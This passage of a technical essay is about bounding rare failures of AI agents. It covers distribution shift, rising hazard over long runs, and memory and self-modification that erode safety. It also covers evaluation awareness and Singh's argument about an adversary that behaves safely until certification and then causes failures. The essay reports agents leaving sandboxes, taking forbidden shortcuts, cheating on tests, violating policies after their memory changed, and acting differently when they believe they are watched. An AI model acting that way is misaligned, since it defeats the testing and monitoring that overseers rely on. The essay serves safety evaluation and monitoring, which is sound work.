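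If a mechanism that causes failures never appeared in testing, the developer can bound its frequency only with the rule of three. After 1,000 queries that bound is 0.3%, the same as from a pass/fail test, and any lower forecast depends on assuming that no such mechanism exists. That assumption may be reasonable for rewordings of a single request, but it is much harder to defend for an agent's tasks, where the unseen mechanism could be a misconfigured network or an impossible goal.

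### A different mix of queries

The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same mix. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens if the mix changes, and they note that adversaries may adapt and users may find new uses for a model.

In their password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error rose 4.5-fold. They also prove that two mixes of prompts can be almost identical by common overall measures of difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. A developer who compares the average test task with the average customer task could therefore find a close match and still have a poor forecast.

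A limit on how much the tail changes is more useful. If no level of risk is more than R times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can make the forecast for R × n queries instead of n. In the earlier example, if risky queries became up to ten times as common, the worst query's probability would rise from 0.02 to 0.05 with a slope of 8, and from 0.19 to 0.40 with a slope of 4. Those are increases by a factor of two to three, while changing the slope from 8 to 4 raises the probability by a factor of about eight or more. No value of R is large enough to account for a kind of query that was absent from the test.

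Angell and colleagues ran another check that kept the mix the same. They had importance sampling estimates of the elicitation probability for 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions. They used a random 30% of these to predict the chance that the worst of a set of unseen rewordings would exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions agreed well with the remaining 70%. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the first and, with 25 rewordings of each question, almost every question would have appeared in both.

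### Agents, and training them to be predictable

None of these forecasts concerned a language model agent working for hours in an environment. In the closest experiment, a small one by Schwarzer and Niekum, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. Each grid layout counted as a task, and the score was the agent's *regret*, the amount by which its expected result fell short of the best possible.

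Regret varies among layouts even if the agent never fails badly, so the method can fit a distribution to it. The researchers could calculate regret exactly because the grid was small. For most real tasks, nobody knows the best possible result, so they can't calculate regret exactly. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox to finish a task might also have very little regret, unless the measure penalizes the violation.

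The researchers deliberately made the test miss a rare kind of task. About 0.15% of layouts contained many traps, so a test set of 96 layouts usually included none, while a deployment set of 1,920 included about three. As expected, the forecast was too low.

They changed the agent instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjusted the agent to reduce the forecast error. On new layouts, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, and the worst regret fell to less than a third of its earlier value. Ordinary training to improve performance reduced the forecast error about as much, by a factor of 15. Adding a simple correction learned from the training tasks raised these factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training. In the password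 experiment, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training.

Training for predictability can make a model worse, because a model that always fails is easy to forecast. In one version of the password experiment without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a task's risk score. They also warn that a model might lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training. They found no such leaks in thousands of longer replies from one trained model.

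This training does not solve the problem of an unknown mechanism, because developers can't include a route to containment failure in the training tasks if they have never seen it. The agent could learn to handle layouts with many traps because its training tasks included them, and the researchers tested it only on new examples of the same kinds.

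## Stationarity, and agents that learn or change

The transport assumption is one of three assumptions that are easy to run together when treating an agent's failure probability as a fixed number:

- *Constant hazard* within a run: the chance of failing in the next moment stays the same from start to finish.
- *Run-to-run stationarity*: all runs follow the same probability law.
- *Transport* from test to deployment: the probabilities measured in the test hold in deployment, or at least cap those met there.

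An agent can meet one of these stationarity assumptions and break another. If an agent forgets everything between runs but becomes more likely to fail as each run goes on, its hazard rises within each run, but every run follows the same probability distribution. If an agent keeps notes, its hazard may stay constant within each run but rise from one run to the next. Either agent may also behave differently for customers than in the test environment.

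| Method | Constant hazard within a run | Same law from run to run | Same law in test and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | Only if the tester counts hours instead of runs | Yes | Yes |
| Importance sampling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Milestone tests | No | Not exactly, but the cap on success must hold whatever the agent has learned | Yes, as a cap |
| Extreme value methods | No, if the score covers the whole run | Yes, with room for weak dependence | Yes, including the extreme tail |

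Splitting works even if a late stage is far riskier than an early one, because it measures each stage separately. But it starts thousands of runs from saved copies, and multiplying the stage probabilities makes sense only if the copies follow the same probability distribution as the original runs. If one copy could pass what it learned to the next, the later stages would be measured on a different agent.

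The "No" entries for constant hazard also hold only if test runs last as long as deployed ones. If test runs are shorter, every method needs an assumption about the untested hours.

### Hazard within a run

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 one-hour runs without a failure, and customers will run it for 30 hours at a time. The *cumulative hazard* H(t) is the hazard added up over the first t hours, and the chance of no failure in that time is e^(−H(t)). The 1,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence that H(1) is at most 2.996/1,000, or about 0.003.

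If the hazard is constant, H(30) is at most 30 × 0.003 = 0.09, and the bound for a 30-hour run is

1 − e^(−0.09) = 8.6%.

If the hazard rises in proportion to time, the cumulative hazard grows with the square of time. H(30) is then at most 900 × 0.003 = 2.7, and the bound is

1 − e^(−2.7) = 93%.

A *Weibull* model covers both cases with one shape parameter k, by setting H(t) = H(1) × t^k.

| Shape k | Hazard during the run | 95% bound for a 30-hour run |
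|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 2.3% |
| 1 | Stays constant | 8.6% |
| 1.5 | Rises with the square root of time | 39% |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to time | 93% |

We can't tell from a clean record which row applies. If failures begin only in the second hour, one-hour runs give no bound. This is a realistic worry, given how late Anthropic's Opus 4.7 run went wrong.

The developer could instead use the same computing time for 33 runs of 30 hours each. If all 33 are clean, the bound is 8.7% however the hazard changes during a run. One-hour runs therefore give a clearly better bound only if the hazard falls, and a much worse one if it rises.

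Researchers have estimated the Weibull shape parameter, k, only for ordinary task failure. Ord based his later view that the hazard declines, given in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), on an analysis by Gus Hamilton that put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. He also warned that the tails are deeply uncertain. The Weibull curve and METR's usual curve fit the data about equally well, but the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

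Zhao, who showed that such curves can't reveal whether the hazard rises or falls over time, uses pairs of runs instead. An agent is as likely to succeed at a task twice as it is to succeed once at a task with double the cumulative hazard. If the hazard is constant, that second task is twice as long, but if the hazard rises in proportion to time, it is only about 1.4 (√2) times as long. For frontier models, the median estimates correspond to a k of about 2.6 in the earlier release of METR's data and 1.9 in the later one.

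These estimates describe a rising hazard only if a long task is like a short task that goes on for longer. Otherwise, they may just mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs to do it. Published estimates of k run from 0.6 to above 2, which would put the 30-hour bound anywhere from 2% to nearly 100%. None of these estimates is about agents leaving an environment.

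### More turns, and users who adapt

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on boundary violations. It is a benchmark that tested 13 models using tools on behalf of a simulated user. In the adversarial cases, the user tries over many turns to get the model to take an action that the policy prohibits. The researchers varied the number of turns allowed and tested a user who did not see the model's replies. For five of the models, the next table gives the percentage of trajectories that ended in a prohibited action.

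| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Full length, user does not adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 | 37 |

The violation rate rose with the number of turns for every model, but more slowly than it would under a constant hazard. At a constant 5% per turn, GPT-4o would have reached 34% after eight turns instead of the observed 17%.

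A mixture of easy and hard cases could explain this. GPT-4o failed 23% of the time when the researchers ran each case once, and 42% of cases produced at least one failure in five runs. If every case had carried the same 23% risk, 73% of cases would have produced at least one failure in five runs. Some cases are therefore much riskier than others, and this variation can make the pooled hazard fall, as it can for ordinary tasks.

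For the safest models, the one-turn test was simply uninformative. It recorded 0% for Opus 4.6, which later reached 4%.

Asif and colleagues also examined the timing of 16 failures. None occurred in the first four turns, and half had occurred by turn 11. Across the benchmark, the rates at four turns were already about half the full-length rates, so these 16 can't be typical unless users with few turns attack sooner. They do show that some failures need a long history.

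Adaptive users raised the violation rate by a factor of 1.6 to 4. The hazard therefore depends partly on whoever or whatever the agent is dealing with, and a tester who uses a fixed script may underestimate the rate for users who adapt.

### Agents that remember

If runs are independent but their failure rates differ, a zero-failure bound still holds for the average rate over the test, because unequal rates are no more likely to produce a clean record than equal rates with the same average. The bound does not cover later runs. Suppose the rate starts near zero and rises by the same amount with each run. After 1,000 clean runs, the average is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the rate in the last run could be 0.6%, and the next 1,000 runs could average 0.9% if the rise continues.

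Memory can change the rate much more abruptly. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file, for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. Each agent wrote a note about the session. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes simulated task, where the agent should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

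When they had no memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the required check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so 66–81% of the time and Opus 35–58%, depending on the set of tasks. No attacker was involved, and one harmless session raised the rate at least 35-fold.

The notes were part of the problem, since a grading model judged 93% of them broader than what the user had said. But raw transcripts of the same sessions also raised the rate, to between 10% and 60%. The breadth of a note did not consistently predict unsafe behaviour, so a developer can't rely on reading the notes to find the dangerous ones. The effect of notes also differs between models. In a separate test on coding tasks, they raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5's.

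Because the tasks were chosen so that the remembered preference did not apply, these rates overstate how often memory would cause trouble in ordinary use. They are still strong evidence that testing an agent with an empty memory can miss most of the risk.

A developer who watches the violation rate over months of use can't easily tell whether memory is responsible. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email agent on an Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers:

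1. saved the memory after different numbers of interactions
2. gave the agent the same fixed set of requests with each saved memory, without letting it store anything new
3. repeated the requests with no memory, and counted violations that only the version with memory committed and that were traceable to its contents.

These violations tended to become more frequent as memory accumulated, both for office assistants and for agents with access to a computer's files and credentials. The order of the interactions mattered much less than their content. The main set of requests was intended to make violations likely, so the trend is more informative than the rates. A developer could use the same procedure before release, but the results might not hold for a memory larger than the largest one tested.

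### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some agents also change their own *scaffold* (the prompts, code and tools around the model). In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%, although the model's weights had not changed. Other models also became less safe after training on data they had generated.

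*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that a safety certificate holds only for the exact state that the evaluators tested. Taken literally, this means that almost nothing can be certified about an agent that rewrites its notes after every run, because no two of its runs start in the same state. Evaluators would have only one run per state, and one clean run shows only that the chance of a containment break is below 95%, at 95% confidence.

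Testing each change before the agent keeps it is a partial remedy. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, apply each proposed lesson temporarily and test it on tasks it should help with, tasks designed to expose overgeneralisation, and tasks the agent already does well. Even so, 3.6% of the lessons that passed were harmful. If each accepted lesson carries that risk independently, an agent with 20 lessons has a 52% chance of holding at least one harmful one.

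Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that improvements can accumulate over many such changes with high probability. Their rule needs fresh reference data after each accepted change, and it protects average performance, which is a poor guide to rare failures. A change that raises the average success rate by one percentage point could also raise the failure rate from one in a million to one in a thousand. Checking that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand would take about 3,000 failure-free runs after every change.

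The developer can also treat an agent's whole working life as one trial. They start many copies from the same blank state, give each one 500 tasks in a row, and count the copies that ever fail. The lifetimes all follow the same probability distribution, even though successive runs within a lifetime do not. If none of 1,000 copies fails, the test bounds the failure rate at 0.3% per lifetime, the same bound that half a million independent runs would give for an agent without memory. The drawback is that each copy has to do its tasks in order, so 500 tasks of 20 hours each take almost 14 months.

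### Traces left in the world

Wiping the memory or starting from blank copies doesn't help if runs share an environment that keeps the changes earlier runs made. In AISI's tests, an earlier agent left things behind that later agents used, so the later runs took place in a different environment. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) makes the related point that rolling back an agent's changes to itself undoes only the effects the recovery system was built to reverse.

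*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhao from the author of the hazard study) measured how the traces one agent leaves affect the next. The first agent worked in a sandbox for up to seven steps, and a second agent with no memory of those steps continued from the files it left. The second agent violated the sandbox's policy in 11.5% of relays. A test that started from a clean workspace predicted 17.8%, while tests that started from the saved handoff state predicted 11.8–11.9%.

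The clean test overestimated the risk here, but with other traces it could just as easily underestimate the risk. The two agents also violated the policy in the same relay four times as often as they would have if their violations were independent.

Deliberate changes to an environment are easier to study in simulation. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a program learned to merge into traffic while the traffic's density, speed and aggressiveness kept switching.

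| Measure | Ordinary learner | Learner with a filter on unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after a switch | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| Violation rate 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Highest rate in any 1,000 steps | 8.4% | 3.4% |

These figures are weaker evidence about recovery from a change than they seem, because the traffic switched about every two steps and each window therefore contained hundreds of further switches. The peak is also weak evidence of a dangerous period. If violations were independent at a constant 7%, the worst of 20 separate windows would typically reach about 8.5% by chance. A developer who looks for drift in an agent's record should likewise compare the worst week with what chance would produce before treating it as a change.

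### A new model

A new model can make a test record obsolete, even one that was carefully kept stationary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

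Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the newer model often kept trying. Any clean record for the earlier models was therefore partly due to their runs ending before much could go wrong. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, which is one way the hazard can rise. Training the model to remember its instructions made it follow them for longer.

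OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures, added a monitor that reviews whole runs, and gave users more control. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

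The incident is good evidence for starting with limited use, but the replays tested the safeguards only on kinds of failure that had already happened. The following weeks without a failure provide the same kind of evidence as any other zero-failure record.

### Extreme value models for changing conditions

Forecasters of extreme weather have a similar problem, because the climate changes while they collect data. A common answer is to let the parameters of the extreme value distribution depend on *covariates*, which are measured conditions that change over time. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) uses climate indices x₁, x₂ and so on, and sets

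parameter at time t = α + β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + …

For an agent, one covariate could be the number of sessions in its memory. In the earlier example, 1% of runs score above a threshold, the tail is exponential with a scale of one unit, and failure lies ten units above the threshold, so the failure rate is 1 in 2.2 million. Now suppose that in tests with up to 100 remembered sessions, the tail moves up by one unit per 100 sessions. Each one-unit move multiplies the failure rate by e, or about 2.7. If that trend continued, the rate with 500 sessions in memory would be about 1 in 15,000.

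This forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the standard error of the slope is 0.2 units per 100 sessions, the 95% interval at 500 sessions runs from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000. The forecast also assumes that the trend continues at five times the largest memory tested and that no other condition matters.

The forecaster also has to supply the future conditions. *Nonstationary POT modelling of air pollution concentrations* (2016) calculates how high pollution might go under a traffic and weather scenario that has to come from elsewhere. The rainfall study recommends covariates that are causally linked to the extremes and that climate models can credibly simulate. A developer can predict roughly how many sessions an agent will remember, but nobody can simulate the next AI model as climate models simulate future weather conditions, and "model version" is not a quantity along which a fitted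 line can be extended.

A simpler model that ignores changing conditions sometimes does better. *Statistics of extreme ocean environments* (2018) describes two situations in which such a model still forecasts well. Errors in different directions may cancel, or the threshold may be so high that all the data above it come from the most extreme conditions. A developer could create the second situation deliberately by testing only with the fullest memory and the longest runs. This works if the developer knows which conditions are worst, but OpenAI's experience suggests that is hard to know in advance.

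Clustering needs a different tool, the *extremal index* θ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much extreme values bunch together. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) traces it to work by Leadbetter and others. The maximum of n dependent observations behaves like the maximum of about θ × n independent ones, and 1/θ is roughly the average cluster size.

If one run in 1,000 fails, the expected number of failures in a test of 10,000 runs is ten, whatever θ is. If θ is 1, the chance of seeing no failures is e^(−10), or 0.005%. If θ is 0.1, failures tend to come in clusters of about ten, and that chance rises to e^(−1), or 37%. The zero-failure bound therefore changes from 3/n to 3/(θ × n), which is ten times higher when θ is 0.1.

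The extremal index θ corrects for dependence but not for change over time, because it is a property of stationary sequences. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes that it is hard even to define for non-stationary sequences in general. Leadbetter's theory also requires dependence to fade as observations get further apart, which may not hold for an agent that never deletes a note. A tester can't estimate θ, or the correlation between runs, from a record with no failures, so they would have to estimate θ from near-failures and assume that failures cluster in the same way.

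### Limits on how much the law can change

If a developer can't describe a change, it may still be possible to limit its size. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws give to the same event. If the old and new laws are within a distance d, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d.

Tomashevskiy proves a bound of this kind for a changing environment, where d is the size of the change times a constant for how sensitive safety is to that change. In their theory of self-modifying agents, Cai and colleagues similarly reduce the guaranteed improvement by the accumulated distance when the mix of tasks drifts.

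For rare failures, even a small distance d makes up most of the new bound. If the old rate is at most one in a million and the distance is 1%, the new bound is about 1%. Small changes also add up over a run. If an update changes the distribution of each action by a distance of only 0.0001, the distributions of whole runs with 1,881 actions could differ by as much as 17%. Keeping the new bound near two in a million requires a distance of about one in a million between whole runs, and showing from samples that the distance is this small would be at least as hard as measuring the failure rate directly.

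A limit on ratios, like the one for extreme value forecasts, suits small rates better. If the change makes no failing run more than ten times as likely, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold. But this limit has the same weakness if a new model can fail in a way that the old one practically never did. Either limit has to come from knowledge of the change itself, because it can't be worked out from data collected before the change.

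### Reusing old evidence for a changed agent

The AGENT-RISK framework of Zhao and colleagues asks how much of the old evidence survives a specific change, such as a stricter *gate* (a rule that blocks actions a monitor scores as risky). The developer replays each logged run under the new rule up to the first point where the old and new rules differ. This sorts the runs into three groups:

- If the rules never differ, the logged outcome stands.
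- If the new rule would have stopped the run, the outcome is whatever had happened by then, plus a value for stopping that the developer has declared in advance.
- If the run would have continued differently, the log can't settle the outcome. The developer has to find similar logged cases, rerun the agent from a saved state, or assume the worst.

The researchers tested this with two gates that refuse a risky action and let the agent try again. They had a log of 7,200 sandbox runs with no gate and counted a run as harmful if the agent violated the sandbox's policy.

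| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would block an action | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate from the log alone | 24% to 35% | 10% to 45% |
| Harm rate after rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

They had decided beforehand to approve a gate only if its harm rate was below 25% with 95% confidence and enough tasks still succeeded. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, they could reject gate 1 and approve gate 2, which matched the decisions from the live runs. With the log already available, the reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

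The method substantially reduces the number of reruns needed after changes of this kind, but the experiment accepted errors of up to 1.5 percentage points, which is 15,000 times a failure rate of one in a million. Suppose the old log contains no failures and a new gate affects 14% of runs. Every affected run could fail, so the log alone can't rule out a failure rate of 14%. Showing that the affected runs add less than one in a million to the overall rate would take about 420,000 reruns without a failure. Testing the whole system again would take three million, about seven times as many, because it would also repeat the unaffected runs.

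The framework also assumes that nothing else changes, which rules out an unannounced update to a tool or to a model whose name stays the same. It further assumes that the agent does not react to the change in advance. This assumption failed when the researchers told the agent about the gate, because the agent then abandoned more tasks than the replay had predicted.

Changing the model is permitted, but the old log may then provide no evidence about the new one. When the researchers gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged runs, it reproduced none of them, although the original model had reproduced them all. Replay therefore couldn't show how any of the 99 runs would have ended with the new model, and the evidence would have to come from new runs that started at the first step.

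## Behaviour that changes after the test, and measurement during deployment

An agent whose behaviour drifts because it gathers notes or its environment changes will also drift in a long enough test. An agent whose behaviour depends on whether it is being tested is harder to catch, because its failure rate may stay constant throughout testing. The model and its notes can be the same before and after release, with only the evidence about its situation changing.

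Suppose an agent's failure rate starts at zero and rises by one in a million with each run. It has a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without a failure, but it will almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000. Running more tests would not expose a second agent that fails in 1 of every 100 customer runs but never in a test.

### Suspicion and behaviour

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

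An agent can suspect a test and still act as it would anywhere else. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test, and suppose it fails at one rate when suspicious and at another when not. If those two rates are the same in testing and deployment, then

test rate − deployment rate = (s in testing − s in deployment) × (rate when suspicious − rate when not).

The test is misleading only if both brackets are nonzero. The 96% roughly measures s in testing and gives no information about the other three quantities.

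cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar distinction between a model's awareness of testing and its *evaluation invariance*, which means acting the same way whether or not it believes it is under test. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

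*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, and from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one added line in one environment.

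If those rates applied generally, and a model suspected a test in 96% of test runs but only 10% of customer runs, Fable 5.2 would take shortcuts in 8% of test runs and 31% of customer runs. Fable 5.1 would take them in 53% and 57%. The real gap for Fable 5.2 could be larger, because it may also have suspected a test in some runs without the added line.

Suspicion of being tested can also raise the test rate, if a model does things in a supposed simulation that it would refuse to do to real people. But a model's statements about its surroundings are a poor guide to its actions. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied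 simulated versions of the AISI incident and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the setting is simulated. The same advice makes sense for estimating rates, because a tester who discards those runs is excluding failures on the basis of the model's own account.

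### Singh's argument

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) shows how much harm a change of behaviour could do if the test showed no sign of it. The paper considers an outside adversary who can interfere with what an agent reads or receives from its tools, so the agent itself does not have to be deceptive. An evaluator tests the agent as a black box and then decides whether to certify that its failure rate is acceptable.

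The argument has five premises:

1. The adversary can hold back, and while it does, everything the evaluator observes has exactly the probability law of a safe system. A matching failure rate is not enough, because the whole pattern of observations has to match.
2. The adversary learns of the certificate before its next chance to act.
3. The certificate is final. Nobody uses later results to withdraw it.
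4. The adversary keeps its access after certification, and using that access raises the failure probability.
5. The evaluator certifies a safe system with probability at least 1 − γ. Without this premise, the evaluator could prevent all harm by never certifying anything.

Let H be the number of uninspected trials after certification, p the failure probability per trial without interference, and v the probability with it. Since the adversary's restraint makes the agent look exactly like a safe one, the evaluator certifies it just as often, with probability at least 1 − γ. Each of the H later trials then adds v − p to the expected number of failures. By holding back until certification and interfering from then on, the adversary causes an expected excess of at least

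H × (v − p) × (1 − γ).

If H = 40, v = 0.9, p = 0.225 and γ = 0.05, forty trials would produce 9 failures without interference and 36 with it, a difference of 27. Multiplying by the 95% chance of certification gives 25.65, or about 26 extra failures.

The size of the test does not appear in the formula. A longer test, an adaptive test, or a test with secret random choices would all measure the same well-behaved system. In one of Singh's examples, ruling out a failure rate one percentage point above the reference rate takes about 22,900 trials, and only 40 are available. The stricter test supports a stronger claim about behaviour during the test, but it does not change the bound on later harm. The failure rate really was low when the evaluator measured it, so the certificate is not a statistical error.

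The formula also gives a large number of extra failures when failures are rare. If interference raises the failure rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, a million uninspected runs would contain about 950 extra failures.

Certifying later helps only if it leaves fewer uninspected trials. With 40 trials in total and v = 0.9, up to about 32 failures can follow a certificate issued after trial 5, compared with 9 for one issued after trial 30. If a certificate is always followed by H uninspected trials, delaying it doesn't help.

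### How likely the premises are

An outside adversary can easily make an agent look exactly like a safe system during testing by doing nothing. The adversary could realistically have continuing access to any agent that reads web pages or emails written by strangers. Product launches are public, so the adversary would usually know when testing had ended.

Singh's weakest premise is that the certificate is final. Developers can withdraw a model, and OpenAI paused one after limited internal use. Singh notes that NIST's risk framework calls for monitoring after deployment and that the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Singh also reviewed published safety claims from large developers, and says the review does not establish that any of them allows uninspected deployment. However, a developer that reads only a small sample of transcripts falls between Singh's premise of no inspection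 and full monitoring.

The theorem does not estimate how often ordinary agents behave like this. To act as the adversary on its own, a model would have to behave safely throughout testing, recognise that it had been released, and then act differently. The 2026 incidents do not fit that description, because those models broke limits during evaluations.

In practice, however, an agent would not need to imitate a safe one exactly. If it gave itself away once in 100,000 test runs, a test of 1,000 runs would catch it only 1% of the time. Behaviour can also change after the test without any intent on the agent's part. An agent that fails only in a situation the tests never contain will look safe in every test, and the same arithmetic applies once customers put it in that situation. Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no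 solution within its scope, and its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that in the incidents. This kind of accidental change seems much more likely than a model deliberately behaving well until it has passed its tests.

### What the experiments found

Singh tried the strategy in two simulated settings. In the first, language models controlled pairs of robots, and a failure was a command that brought the two robots too close together. A simple program waited until after certification to interfere. In its most successful campaign, 34 of the 36 later episodes were failures. Two other campaigns, in which the program could change course less often, had 23 failures in 30 episodes and 14 in 31.

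The test in these campaigns was very easy to pass. It ruled out only a failure rate of 88%, and in the most successful campaign three clean trials were enough for a certificate. Singh describes this as a diagnostic setting, not a proposed safety threshold. The counts show that an adversary can carry out the switch, but the claim that a stricter test would not prevent it comes from the theorem.

The second setting was a simulated bank in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Singh ran 48 assessments, all of which ended in certification, and followed each with two versions of the same four tasks. The agent committed 96 security violations in the 192 tasks with interference and none in 191 tasks without it, where one more task timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, interference led to an average of 1.98 more violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to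 2.29. This is the strongest of the experiments because the interference was assigned at random and everything else matched.

Singh also tested whether an adversary needs to see the certificate. Singh instructed a language model to cause violations after certification and, before each task, gave it a signal indicating whether the assessment was still running. The signal was right 80% of the time. During the assessment, the model's average estimate of the probability that certification had passed was 7%, and afterwards it was 74%. The model caused 199 violations over 96 trajectories, compared with 135 when the signal was random.

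Missing outcomes make that advantage less certain. If every missing outcome counted against the informed model, its lead would shrink from 0.67 violations per trajectory to 0.28, which chance could explain. A program that ignored the signals and always began at task 18 caused 170 violations, and chance could also explain the difference from 199. In one of the robot campaigns, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play the adversary. None of the experiments tested whether an agent changes its behaviour after release.

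### A bound that holds at every look

The natural reply to Singh's argument is to keep measuring during deployment and updating the certificate. The developer then observes the deployed process directly, so it no longer needs the transport assumption for the runs it has watched. But most confidence bounds assume a sample size fixed in advance, whereas the developer will check the record every day and may act on it at any time.

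The zero-failure bound remains valid when the developer checks the results repeatedly, as long as the count starts at the first run and no failure has occurred. It is no longer valid if the developer starts a new count after each failure. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, each new count has a 5% chance of reaching 3,000 clean runs, the point at which the rule of three puts the rate below 1 in 1,000. After 14 such counts, there is a 51% chance that at least one has wrongly put the rate below that level.

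An *anytime-valid bound* stays correct however often the developer inspects the data and whenever observation stops. Singh builds one on *Ville's inequality*, which can be illustrated with gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money, never goes into debt, and makes only bets that are not favourable on average. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long they play. For α = 5%, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

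To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The average final stake can't exceed the starting stake of 1, because no bet was favourable. If more than 5% of gamblers finished with at least 20, they alone would push the average above 1.

A monitor can use this by betting against the claim that the agent is safe. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most 1%, and the monitor bets that it is 10%. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.90/0.99 = 0.909. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

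0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1,

so the bet is exactly fair. At any lower rate it loses money on average.

| Runs | Result | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Clean | 0.62 |
| 6 | Failure | 6.2 |
| 7 to 10 | Clean | 4.2 |
| 11 | Failure | 42 |

The stake passes 20 at run 11, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the agent's chance of failure on each run is at most 1%, whatever happened in earlier runs, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole deployment. The runs do not have to be independent.

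The developer can also bet the other way to obtain an upper bound. To rule out a rate q, bet that the true rate is a tenth of q. Each clean run then multiplies the stake by about 1 + 0.9q, each failure divides it by 10, and a stake of 20 rules out q. For small rates, the highest value still standing after n runs and k failures is about

(3.0 + 2.3k) / (0.9n).

| Failures so far | Anytime-valid bound | Bound for a sample size fixed in advance |
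|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3/n | 3.0/n |
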